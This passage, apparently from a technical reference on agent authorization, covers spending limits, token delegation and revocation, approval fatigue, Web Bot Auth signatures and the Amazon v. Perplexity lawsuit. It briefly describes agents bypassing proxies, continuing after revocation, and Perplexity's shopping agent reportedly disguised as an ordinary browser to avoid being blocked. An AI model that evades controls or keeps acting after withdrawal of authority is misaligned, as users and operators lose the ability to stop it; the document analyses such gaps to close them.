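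A flexible budget needs a running total that every purchase goes through. AP2 has a constraint for this, meant for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly: the new amount plus all earlier amounts must not exceed the maximum. The hard part is keeping the total correct when purchases overlap. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, point out that two requests can defeat a limit by reading the same balance at once. They propose reserving the money before issuing a single-use permission to spend it. Their paper describes their own company's product, but the method doesn't depend on it. Here are two requests that arrive at the same moment against Ana's 800 euros:

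| | Check the total, then add to it | Reserve in a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Request for 510 euros | Finds 0 spent and approves | Reserves 510 and leaves 290 |
| Request for 420 euros | Finds 0 spent and approves | Finds 290 left and refuses |
| Total | 930 euros | 510 euros |

The party that keeps the budget needs to store three numbers: the limit B, the amount already spent S, and the amount R reserved for purchases in progress. It approves a new purchase of amount x only if S + R + x ≤ B, and it must check this and increase R by x in one indivisible step. It then moves x from R to S if the purchase succeeds, or subtracts x from R if it fails. Louck tested the same principle with three simultaneous requests for 60 units each from a budget of 100, and exactly one succeeded.

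Lost replies are harder to handle. If the hotel never confirms the 510-euro booking, the budget keeper can't determine whether Ana has a room. Releasing the money could lead to an overspend, and holding it could stop her from booking anywhere else. If each purchase has a unique number, the agent can repeat the request and the hotel can recognise the repeat instead of booking a second room.

Someone also has to keep track of the total. For card payments the credential provider is the obvious choice, but if Ana's mandate allowed cards from two wallets, each wallet might count only its own payments. She could avoid this by limiting the mandate to one card. Limiting an agent to 50 emails or 200 customer records across several services would be harder, because there is no equivalent of a card issuer that sees every request. Whoever kept the total would also learn about everything the agent does,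 which is a privacy problem.

### Tasks that don't fit narrow limits

Some services will still offer only broad scopes. A company can put a proxy in front of such a service to hold the broad credential and check each request against narrower rules. Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems of this kind. Progent checks the details of each tool call, MiniScope keeps reusable credentials away from the agent, and ceLLMate intercepts requests from a web browser, where limits on access tokens have no effect. All of these systems depend on the proxy correctly identifying what a request will do and on the agent being unable to bypass the proxy.

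The access a task requires may also be unclear at the start. According to Zhou and Zhang, users usually state a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it learns more. Ana's agent may find that every hotel is full and that an apartment site requires a copy of her passport. Giving the agent access to the passport at the outset would be excessive for most trips, so it is better to start with permission to search and add more when the task requires it. Only Ana or a rule she has set can allow the agent to send the passport, so the agent has to treat the site's text as information and not as permission.

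Long tasks conflict with short expiry times. If Ana asks her agent to book a room if the price drops below 800 euros in the next three weeks, a one-hour token will expire long before the task ends. A refresh token lets the agent obtain new access tokens, but it can also give the agent three weeks of unsupervised authority. It would be safer to limit the task and the token separately. Ana could approve an end date for the task, while each access token lasts ten minutes. Before every renewal, the authorization server could check that the task is still open and the budget unspent.

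Zhou and Zhang also warn about delayed actions. An agent might queue a payment on Monday for a service to send on Friday, after Ana's permission has expired. A check on Monday would pass, so the service has to check again just before it sends the money. The second check also matters if Ana withdraws her permission early.

### Approval fatigue and plans approved in advance

Asking Ana about every uncertain step would solve many of these problems if she considered each request carefully, but evidence from phones suggests that she might not. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested when installing it. An earlier study by Felt and colleagues, *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), found that about a third of 940 apps had more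 permissions than they needed.

Neither study measured AI agents, and both concerned permissions that users granted once, at installation. They don't show how users respond to repeated requests in one day, or how much unneeded access companies give to agents. But an agent may ask for permission far more often than a phone app, and its developers have the same incentive to request broad access and avoid errors later.

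Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST suggest that the user instead approve a plan beforehand. Ana could see a single screen showing that the agent will search three booking sites, reserve one refundable room for up to 800 euros, pay with her usual card and email her the confirmation. The agent would then contact her only if it needed to do anything outside the plan. Like the consent screen in the On-Behalf-Of draft, this works only if she sees the plan.

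The plan also has to become limits that a service can enforce. AP2's open mandates do this for payments, and some research in Zhou and Zhang's survey applies the idea more widely. MiniScope selects permissions that cover a proposed plan. Prudentia takes the rules into account during planning so that the agent has fewer reasons to ask. Janus settles familiar requests with standing rules and leaves the rest to an assistant that can consult the user.

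An approved plan isn't necessarily a cautious one, because two plans can reach the same goal with very different access. One might search hotel sites as an anonymous visitor, and another might read all of Ana's email to find out where she has stayed before. If the agent drafted only the second, Ana might approve it without knowing about the first. A planner could compare several plans and show her the one that needs the least authority, but someone would have to decide how to compare access to email with, say, access to a bank account.

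### Sample wording for limits

The wording below is this reference's own.

> (1) A token derived from another token MUST NOT permit an action that the earlier token does not permit, and MUST NOT expire later. An authorization server that cannot compare the two sets of permissions MUST refuse to issue the new token. (2) If a user sets a limit on a total, the grant MUST name one party that keeps the total. That party MUST check and reserve each amount in a single step, and MUST count the use of every derived token. (3) A party that verifies a single-use authorization MUST reject a second use and MUST NOT rely on the agent to prevent one. (4) A grant to an agent MUST have an end date. Before each renewal, an authorization server MUST check that this date has not passed and that no limit on a total has been reached. (5) If a user approves a plan in advance, the authorization server MUST express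 it as limits that a service can check without consulting the agent, and MUST obtain the user's approval for anything outside them.

The first clause belongs in the OAuth working group, since NIST's August post listed narrowing permissions along a chain as unfinished work. The clause's second sentence will cause trouble for companies with vaguely defined scopes, because exchanges that work today would fail. A working group might soften that sentence by letting a server copy the earlier permissions unchanged when it can't compare them, which would keep the subset rule, but the permissions would not narrow.

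The second clause makes the budget keeper a single point of failure. If it goes offline, Ana's agent can't buy anything, and implementers may object to that. But the clause applies only when a user has set a total, and for a spending limit, refusing a purchase is usually better than losing track of how much has been spent. The simulation by Lan and colleagues suggests that the checks themselves are fast, but they didn't measure the network delay that a request to a budget keeper at another company would add.

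For AP2, the third clause would mostly mean changing MAY to MUST for the parties that verify mandates. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where two working groups will continue to standardise it. A safety organisation that isn't a FIDO member may find it easier to comment through the public code repository.

The fourth clause sets no maximum length, because a three-week hotel search and a nightly price update require grants of different lengths. It would still rule out grants that continue because nobody remembers to end them. The fifth clause will be the hardest to implement outside payments, since few services can yet enforce a rule such as "refundable rooms only". Until they can, the server would have to leave that rule out of the plan it shows Ana, or ask her when the agent has found a room.

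## Revoking authority that has already been passed on

An end date stops an agent at a time chosen in advance, but Ana may want to stop it sooner. She notices that her travel agent is looking at hotels in the wrong city and withdraws its permission on the authorization server's website. Seconds earlier, the hotel finder received its own token. Ana's screen now shows that she has cancelled the agent's access, but the hotel finder can still use its token to book a room.

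### Why the sub-agent can continue

The hotel finder's token is self-contained, so the booking service can check it without contacting the authorization server, and Ana's withdrawal doesn't affect the result of the check. This design is popular because the booking service can check tokens quickly and keeps working if the authorization server goes offline.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) gives OAuth a standard way to cancel tokens. An agent sends a token it no longer needs to a revocation endpoint, which is an address at the authorization server. The server checks the agent's credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that agent, and invalidates the token. The standard requires servers to support this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Immediately revoking a self-contained access token also requires the authorization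 server and the booking service to communicate, and there was no standard for that at the time.

The endpoint doesn't help much with the hotel finder. A server cancels a token only for the agent it was issued to, so the travel agent can't use the endpoint to cancel the hotel finder's token. If the travel agent cancels its own refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens SHOULD also cancel those based on the same grant. But the hotel finder's token may come from another company's server, and Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no way to notify that server.

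### How long the authority can last

Suppose every token lasts 60 minutes, and each holder exchanges its token shortly before it expires. The hotel finder passes its authority to a room checker, which passes it to a booking agent. None of the servers checks whether Ana's grant is still in force.

| Holder | Token issued | Expiry if each exchange starts a fresh clock | Expiry if no token may outlast its parent |
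|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel finder | 14:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| Room checker | 14:59 | 15:59 | 15:00 |
| Booking agent | 15:58 | 16:58 | No token, because the room checker's has expired |

If each new token gets a full lifetime, Ana's authority is still usable 178 minutes after she withdrew it. In general, n successive tokens, each with a lifetime of L, can keep authority usable for almost n × L. If nothing limits the number of exchanges, there is no upper bound. If each token must expire no later than its parent, the maximum falls to L, however long the chain is. Here that is 60 minutes, or 5 minutes if the first token lasts 5.

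Checking Ana's grant at every exchange would also stop the chain at 15:00, but the room checker's server would have to contact Ana's server, which may belong to a company it has no connection with. To apply the cap, the room checker's server only has to read the expiry time in the token it already has, so the cap is the easier rule to ask for. The cap also follows from the attenuation conditions.

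Shorter-lived tokens mean more work for the authorization server. If 100,000 agents run at once, one-hour tokens require about 28 renewals a second and five-minute tokens about 333.

### Getting the news to the hotel

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) also lets the hotel's booking service send a token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active. If the service checks before every call, a withdrawal takes effect on the next call. The service may store replies to reduce traffic, but if it keeps them for ten minutes, it may accept a withdrawn token for that long. It MUST NOT keep a reply past the token's expiry.

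The reply for an inactive token SHOULD NOT include a reason, to limit what outsiders learn about the server's records. The hotel therefore can't distinguish an expired token from one that Ana cancelled in alarm, and nothing prompts it to recheck bookings from the last few minutes. The hotel's queries about her specific token also reveal to the authorization server when and where Ana's agent is active.

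Status lists avoid most of that. In the scheme of Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, each token contains the address of a list and a position in it:

```json
"status": {
  "status_list": {
    "idx": 4127,
    "uri": "https://login.travel.example/statuslists/1"
  }
}
```

The issuer signs and publishes the list, which can use as little as one bit for each token. At one bit each, a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression. The booking service downloads the list and checks position 4127. Since the service fetches the whole list, the issuer can't tell which token the service is checking, a property that Looker and colleagues call herd anonymity.

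The delay depends on how often the issuer publishes a new list and how long the hotel keeps its copy. If those intervals are ten and fifteen minutes, a withdrawn token may work for almost 25 minutes. Such a list would not help with a token that lasts five minutes.

Introspection and status lists share a weakness when authority crosses between companies, because both rely on the token issuer's records, which may be out of date. If the hotel finder's token came from a second server that hasn't been notified of Ana's withdrawal, that server's introspection response and status list will both show the hotel that the token is active.

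The servers therefore need a way to notify each other. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one company send signed security notices to another that has subscribed to them. Its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the notices, including one for revoked sessions. The Foundation approved final versions of both in September 2025. Ana's server could use them to notify the hotel finder's server within seconds if the two companies had already set up a subscription. The companies would also have to agree which agents and derived tokens a notice covers, because the session notice was designed for logins. If a notice were lost, the token would remain valid until it expired.

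Aaron Parecki proposes a broader form of revocation in an Internet-Draft called *Global Token Revocation*. One company's identity provider could send another company's authorization server a single request that names a user, and the server would revoke all of that user's tokens. This would be useful when a laptop is stolen or an employee has just left. It would be excessive for a search in the wrong city, since it could also stop the agent that manages Ana's calendar.

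| Mechanism | Longest delay at the hotel | Load | What it reveals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation endpoint alone | Until a self-contained token expires | One request per withdrawal | Little | Proposed Standard since 2013 |
| Introspection | None if the hotel asks every time, otherwise the time it stores answers | Up to one request per call | The issuer learns where and when Ana's agent acts | Proposed Standard since 2015 |
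| Status list | Publishing interval plus storage time | One download per list and interval | The issuer learns that the hotel uses the list | Approved, and awaiting publication in November 2026 |
| Shared Signals and CAEP | Seconds, if the notice arrives | One notice per subscriber | Each subscriber learns of the withdrawal | Final specifications since September 2025 |
| Global Token Revocation | Until self-contained tokens expire | One request per server | Each server learns that the user's access has ended | Began as one engineer's proposal |
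| Short tokens capped by their parents | The first token's lifetime | One renewal per agent and lifetime | The issuer learns that the agent is still working | Available now |

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends combining delegation tokens that last seconds to minutes with a central revocation service and software that subscribes to its notices. When someone withdraws a delegation, everything passed on from it SHOULD become invalid too. This is feasible inside one company, but Ana's chain crosses several companies and has no central service, so it has to rely more on the cap on expiry.

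### When two people use the same sub-agent

Cancelling everything below the travel agent can also go too far. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben has an events agent that uses the same hotel finder to book rooms for a conference. If Ana's withdrawal shuts down the hotel finder, Ben loses his rooms.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such networks: an agent keeps its access while at least one independent path of authority still leads to it. Let G be the network of all grants, and let reach(G) be the agents that someone entitled to grant authority can reach through it. If a person withdraws grant e, the agents that lose their authority are

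> T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G − e)

where the backslash means "except for". Before Ana's withdrawal, the network reaches the travel agent, the events agent, the hotel finder and the room checker. Afterwards it reaches all of them except the travel agent, so only the travel agent stops. If Ben weren't involved, the hotel finder and the room checker would have to stop as well, even if they ran at other companies.

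To test the rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 agent workflows 20 times each and recorded who delegated to whom. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. They then replayed withdrawals of authority that left a shared agent with another valid delegation path. A system that cancelled everything downstream cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases, while the VERA rule kept it every time. Systems that cancelled only within their own company missed agents in all 880 cases where authority had passed to another company. The workflows ran on a real agent framework, but the researchers designed them, so the counts don't show how often companies would face these errors.

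Processing simultaneous withdrawals separately can leave an agent running with no authority from anyone. Suppose Ana and Ben both cancel the hotel finder's authority at 14:00. A server that processes Ana's withdrawal alone finds that the hotel finder still has Ben's authority, and one that processes Ben's alone finds that it still has Ana's. If the system simply combines the two results, the hotel finder keeps running. In randomly generated networks, combining results this way missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches tested. Such errors would matter most after a security breach, when a company cancels many grants at once.

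The rule determines which agents may continue, but Ben's grant shouldn't let the hotel finder complete Ana's booking. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a shared agent could use one person's grant to continue work for which another person has withdrawn authority. They propose tying each piece of work to the grants that justify it. When Ana withdraws her grant, the hotel finder must drop her booking unless another current grant is sufficient on its own and the system explicitly moves the booking to that grant.

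Someone has to keep a history of grants to determine which actions should still go ahead after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export should go ahead only if a separate grant supports it. A list of current permissions may look the same whether or not that separate grant exists, so it isn't enough to decide whether the export should go ahead.

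VERA assumes that any one path is enough, so it doesn't cover a purchase that needs approval from both Ana and her manager, where either should be able to stop it. It also doesn't address how revocations travel or how long they take. Its proofs let a company check a revocation without consulting a central service, but they contain about two thirds as much data as the full network, so companies would still reveal a good deal about who works with whom.

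### What revocation cannot stop or undo

Ana's booking might no longer need a token. Suppose the booking service accepts the request at 13:59 and puts it in a queue. At 14:00 Ana withdraws her permission, the travel agent acknowledges the cancellation, and its program exits. At 14:02 another part of the booking service takes the request from the queue and confirms the room, even though everything Ana could see suggested that the work had stopped.

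Zhu and Wang propose adding a fence at the service that performs the action. After a recorded moment, the service rejects anything that depends on the withdrawn grant, including requests it has already queued. It also accounts for every action it accepted before that moment. In their tests, cancelling the task alone or withdrawing the grant alone let a late action through, but adding a fence blocked it. The tests covered 17 small scenarios without real outside services, so they show that the logic works but not that a hotel chain could easily adopt it.

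Their system reports one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause an action, it still can, or nobody can tell. A missing reply counts as "nobody can tell", however long the system has waited. Ana's app could show her the same three results instead of showing "cancelled" as soon as the first server replies.

None of these mechanisms can undo a completed action. Revoking a token won't get Ana a refund for a non-refundable room the hotel finder has bought, or recall an email it has sent. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can remain after access to its source ends, so an agent that has copied Ana's passport scan still has it after she revokes its access to her files.

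Revocation also can't stop a process that doesn't need a token. The hotel finder can keep running on its operator's computers, reading public websites and using data it already has. Cancelling Ana's grant doesn't disable any stray password or API key the agent has found. Only the operator or its hosting company can shut down the program, so stopping it promptly depends partly on an owner record that leads to a person on duty.

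Stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm. If Ana's agent has bought a flight and is halfway through booking the hotel, an immediate stop may leave her with a flight and no room. The Coalition for Secure AI allows a grace period for work in progress but favours speed when the risk is high. Any grace period should count toward the maximum delay, because an attacker can use it too.

### What happened with web certificates

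Engineers who resist prompt revocation can point to the web's certificates, which browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site. If someone steals a site's private key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it, but the browser has to find out. Looker and colleagues summarise how the main methods fared. Revocation lists didn't scale well. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser asks the issuer about one certificate, showed the issuer which site the user was visiting. A later version had the site attach a recent reply from the issuer, which partly fixed this but gave the browser less current information.

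When an issuer didn't answer the check, browsers usually accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise one issuer's outage would have made large numbers of sites unreachable. An attacker who could block the check could therefore use a revoked certificate.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and gave privacy as the main reason. In April 2025, certificate issuers and browser makers voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029.

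The four objections to checking agents' tokens online are sound when applied to a rule that every service must check with the issuer on every call. The checks would add load, an outage at one server would stop agents everywhere, services would lose the simplicity of a token they can check alone, and the issuer would learn what each user's agent is doing.

These arguments are weaker against checking selectively. A hotel could accept a five-minute token for a price search and ask the issuer only before it sells a non-refundable room. It might then make one online check for every few hundred calls, and the issuer would learn about the purchase but not about all the searches before it. Richer says that highly sensitive services can choose not to store the issuer's answers. Agents also differ from browsers because a refused booking can wait for the user, so a hotel can refuse when the issuer doesn't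 reply. For highly capable agents, the Coalition for Secure AI requires gateways to refuse in that situation, with a defined fallback such as asking a human.

Short token lifetimes don't remove the need for revocation either, because they only limit the delay before access ends. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the damage as v × (L + d), where v is the number of actions per second, L is the token's lifetime and d is the time a revocation takes to arrive. Even if d is zero, an agent that sends two requests a second could send 7,200 after cancellation with an hourly token, and 600 with a five-minute one. That is a large improvement, but a hijacked agent could still delete many files with 600 requests. The certificate industry didn't rely on expiry alone either. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists, which browser makers can collect and use to inform users' browsers.

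### Who may revoke

Ana should be able to withdraw what she granted, for any reason and without the agent's cooperation. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that users can revoke a grant outside the revocation endpoint, and that an authorization server may invalidate tokens to counter a security threat. The operator should be able to stop its own agent for all users at once, since the operator may be the first to learn that someone has hijacked the agent.

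A service such as the hotel can always refuse requests to itself, but it shouldn't be able to cancel Ana's agent everywhere. A travel site that loses sales to agents, for example, would have a motive to report them as dangerous. The hotel could instead send a report to the operator and to Ana's authorization server, which would decide what to do. Looker and colleagues mention suspension as well as invalidation. Suspension suits a disputed report better, because the server can reverse it without asking Ana to approve everything again.

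The hardest question is whether regulators should be able to revoke an agent's authority directly. A regulator may have good reason to stop an agent, for example if it is attacking hospital systems and its operator can't be reached. But if a worldwide standard gave one government this power, others could demand it too, and some would use it against journalists or opposition groups. It would be safer for a regulator to send a legal order to the operator or to whoever runs the authorization server, who can check that the order is valid and keep a record of it. This is slower, but services under attack can block the agent in the meantime.

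Anyone with the power to revoke can misuse it to shut people out. Lodderstedt and colleagues didn't worry much about attackers at the revocation endpoint, because an attacker with a stolen token could do far more harm by using it than by revoking it. That reasoning no longer holds when someone can revoke a token without having it. A false request to revoke all of Ana's tokens could stop every agent she uses, including one that pays her rent. VERA requires a signature from the company that made the delegation, so that a rival can't forge a revocation. A signature won't help if an abusive partner has Ana's password, so she also needs a notice of each revocation and a way to reverse it.

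### Sample wording for a maximum delay

This reference proposes the following text.

> (1) No resource server may accept a token derived from a withdrawn grant more than five minutes after the authorization server accepts the withdrawal. Authorization servers and resource servers MUST choose token lifetimes, storage times and notices that together meet this limit. (2) A resource server MUST NOT perform an action that it cannot reverse unless it has first confirmed that the original grant is still in force. (3) A resource server MUST apply a withdrawal to requests that it has accepted but not yet carried out. (4) A withdrawal MUST NOT end authority that an agent holds under an independent grant, but the agent MUST NOT use that authority to continue work that depended on the withdrawn grant. (5) The user and the agent's operator MUST each be able to withdraw a grant without the agent's cooperation.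 The authorization server MUST record who withdrew it and notify the user. (6) The authorization server MUST NOT report that an agent's authority has ended until it has evidence of this from every resource server involved or every derived token has expired.

The first clause includes a number that testers can check, which the requests to NIST lacked, and leaves the method open. Five-minute tokens that expire no later than their parent tokens would meet it without any new protocol. A status list would fail if the issuer published it every five minutes and the hotel kept each copy for another five, because the hotel could then take up to ten minutes to learn of a revocation.

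Companies will object that if an authorization server goes offline for six minutes, every agent that depends on it will stop. That is acceptable for a hotel search, but interrupting an agent that controls the temperature of a hospital's medicine store could be worse than revoking its authority late. A working group might allow a longer limit where stopping an agent would endanger people.

The second clause will be hard to meet when the grant comes from a server the hotel has never dealt with. The token would have to include an address where the hotel can ask about the original grant, and that address would reveal which authorization server Ana uses. An intermediary could pass the question on without revealing the address, but the hotel would then have to trust the intermediary's reply.

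The third clause will require the most rebuilding, because many services check permission only when a request arrives. A working group could start with payments and deletions, and give other queued work a later deadline. The sixth clause also needs the expiry cap. Without it, the authorization server might never have a record of how many tokens other companies had derived from Ana's grant, or when the last would expire.

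## Web bot signatures and whether sites should learn who the user is

Expiry and revocation work through tokens, but an agent that operates a web browser may have no token. Suppose Ana's travel agent opens the hotel's ordinary website and fills in the booking form as she would. The hotel may not notice that the visitor is software. Web Bot Auth, a working group at the IETF, is standardising a signature that the agent can attach to its requests so that the website recognises it. Some engineers in the group think websites shouldn't learn this much about their visitors, and their objections apply to any chain that leads from an agent to a person.

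### How a website checks a signature

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a scheme that would work like this for Ana's agent:

1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a request to the hotel's website and signs parts of it with the private key.
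3. It sends the request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a list of the parts it covers, and the address where the hotel can find the key.
4. The hotel's website fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the right key.
5. It uses the key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the website can attribute the request to that address.
6. The hotel applies its own policy. It may allow the request, limit how many more it accepts, or block it.

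The extra headers might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travel-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1791381600; expires=1791381900;
    keyid="NFcWBst6..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k2Qx9...:
```

Here "@authority" is the hotel's domain name. The agent has to sign only that, the key's address and the details in the second header. Anyone who copied this signature from a price search could therefore use it for a booking on the same website until it expired. The sample expires after five minutes, but Meunier and Major recommend only a maximum of 24 hours.

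An agent SHOULD also sign the type of request and the page it is for. To protect the contents of the booking form, it has to include a hash of them in what it signs. Meunier and Major don't require the hash because most automated requests only fetch pages, and an agent would have to hold each form in memory before sending it. In a dispute over a 1,150-euro room, a signature without the hash would not show which room the agent had ordered.

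### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a certain web address signed certain parts of a request. The draft explicitly states that this doesn't establish who operates the agent.

| What the hotel may want to know | Does a valid signature show it? |
|---|---|
| Whether the same party visited yesterday | Yes, if it used the same address |
| Which domain stands behind the key | Yes, if the key is in the directory at the fixed address |
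| Which company runs the agent | Only if the hotel knows who owns the domain |
| Whether Ana is the user | No |
| Whether Ana allowed the booking | No |
| Whether the agent behaves well | No |

An operator with a bad record can abandon its domain and start again with another. Meunier and Major accept this, because the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. They also warn websites not to conclude anything from a missing signature, since most requests have none.

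The scheme has no revocation mechanism. If someone steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its directory, and the hotel will accept the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In the draft's example, that could take a day. If the directory is offline, the hotel has to keep using its existing copy, because otherwise one outage would invalidate the company's keys at every website.

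### What the group may work on

The IETF's steering group (IESG) announced the new working group on 23 October 2025 in *WG Action* (2025). The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, covers websites that mainly serve people. The group may work on authenticating search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, crawlers that collect AI training data, and AI agents that use websites for someone. It may not work on authenticating the end user, assigning reputations to bots, or detecting bots that don't take part.

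An earlier version of the charter, *DRAFT Charter*, put end users out of scope only "for now". The approved text omits those words and no longer gives regulatory compliance as a reason for bots to identify themselves, although Meunier and Major still mention it in their introduction. A safety organisation that wants websites to learn about users would therefore have to change the charter first.

The charter set three deliverables: a way to authenticate bots, a way for bots to provide more information about themselves, and guidance on operating the system. The first two were due at the steering group in April 2026 and the third in August. The signature draft became a working group document only on 1 September, according to the history page for the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), so the group missed the April deadline. That version of the draft expires in March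 2027.

The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a Signature Agent Card for the second deliverable. An operator would use the card to state its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The hotel could use the card to find out whom to call, but would have only the operator's word that the details were true. In September the proposal was still an individual draft.

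The group is also considering a very different draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes (2026)), which aims to let a website limit a bot's requests without learning which bot it is. The agenda for the July 2026 meeting in Vienna gave this draft and the signature draft 40 minutes each (IETF (2026)).

### Disputes since 2025

The disagreement over AI agents goes back to the BoF on 21 July 2025, where the presenters included Cloudflare, the BBC, Google and OpenAI. *webbotauth* (2025), a summary that doesn't name the speakers, reports that participants differed on whether the work should cover agents at all. *Web Bot Auth* (Nottingham, 2025), the request to hold the BoF, called agentic uses "more uncertain and complex" and left most of them out. The approved charter includes agents that use websites for a person but excludes agents that call an API or each other.

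The group met in Montréal on 4 November 2025, twelve days after the IETF had formed it. Aaron Parecki asked whether it should limit itself to crawlers (minutes, IETF (2025)). David Schinazi, one of the chairs, replied that most cases involved crawlers but that the charter also covered agents. The distinction matters for privacy because a crawler visits a website on behalf of the company that runs it, while an agent's visits can reveal something about Ana.

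Other speakers questioned whether bots should have to identify themselves. Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, checking what price a website shows an anonymous visitor. If the bot had to identify itself, the website could show it a different price. Samuel Schlesinger found the example compelling and said it would be a bad outcome if the group's work let a website block Consumer Reports. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and suggested that the group work on protecting websites from heavy traffic rather than on telling bots apart.

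Signing is voluntary under the current draft, but a website can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. If enough websites did this, bots would have to identify themselves even though the standard doesn't require it.

Martin Thomson said the underlying problem was reputation, since websites want to offer better service to bots they trust. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour. John Levine compared the problem to spam, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades. The charter keeps reputation out of the standard, but each website will still judge bots by their records in its own way.

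Those judgements could favour large companies. Nottingham warned of centralisation because bots build up a reputation over time, so new operators are at a disadvantage. Gillmor thought that if websites and unidentified bots kept trying to outwit each other anyway, the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Cooper said commercial operators would manage and that the group should worry about independent ones with little money. Earlier in the meeting, Thibault Meunier had said he also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet.

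The signature scheme could help small operators get that access because they don't have to register with anyone. A small developer with a domain can publish a key, which is much cheaper than buying a block of internet addresses for websites to recognise. But websites can let a proxy check signatures for them, and a few large proxy companies could end up deciding which bots reach much of the web. Participants raised a similar fear at the BoF. The draft charter included a warning against new "choke points" around bot identity, and the approved charter includes a request that the group avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

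Schinazi ended the Montréal meeting by conceding that the chairs had perhaps moved too fast and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. Several speakers had asked for use cases first, and Nottingham has since collected a list, which both current drafts go through. Under Meunier and Major's scheme, a website can audit a bot's behaviour by grouping its logs by signing address. Rescorla and Barnes's draft doesn't support auditing or lists of blocked bots, and they say that leaving some uses out is intentional.

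### Amazon v. Perplexity

Voluntary signatures don't help when an operator gains nothing from being recognised. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. When it shops on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

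Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to identify its assistant in the line of text that browsers send with each request. Doing so would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon says Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it (The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

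Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but stays kept it from taking effect while Perplexity appealed (Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026)).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user had accessed Amazon, since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. At oral argument, Judge Eric Tung had tried out a different analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in (Stockopedia).

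The decision depends on where the software runs. If Ana's agent runs in her browser, she is probably the one accessing the hotel's website under this law. If the same agent runs on its operator's servers and contacts the hotel from there, a court might decide that the operator is accessing the website, even though the booking would be identical.

The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. It also worried that a broader reading could expose users to criminal charges for shopping with an AI browser. Its ruling doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. But anyone applying the same reasoning to Ana's 1,150-euro room would look first to Ana, who had the least control over the sub-agent.

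Websites can still enforce their terms of service. In an earlier case about collecting data from LinkedIn, the company hiQ won its CFAA argument at the Ninth Circuit but later accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, after a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray advises businesses to address AI agents in their terms and to strengthen their technical controls. A website could do both by requiring agents in its terms to sign their requests and blocking any unsigned agents it detects.

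Perplexity would have had little reason to sign Comet's requests, since Amazon wanted to block them. Signing would also have been awkward, because Perplexity's servers would have had to produce every signature to keep users from extracting a shared key from their copies of Comet.

The case is not over, as Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear it (FindLaw (2026)). In November, a group of company lawyers still thought it was unsettled whether the user or the agent accesses a system, according to The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don't* (2026).

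### What civil-liberties groups argued

Two groups of organisations supported Perplexity in briefs filed in April 2026. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that journalists and researchers need automated tools to investigate large platforms. It cites research on housing discrimination and election misinformation, and an article by two researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled while they were studying misinformation there. It also mentions allegations that Amazon inflated list prices to make its Prime Day discounts look bigger, the kind of claim Gillmor's price-checking bot could test.

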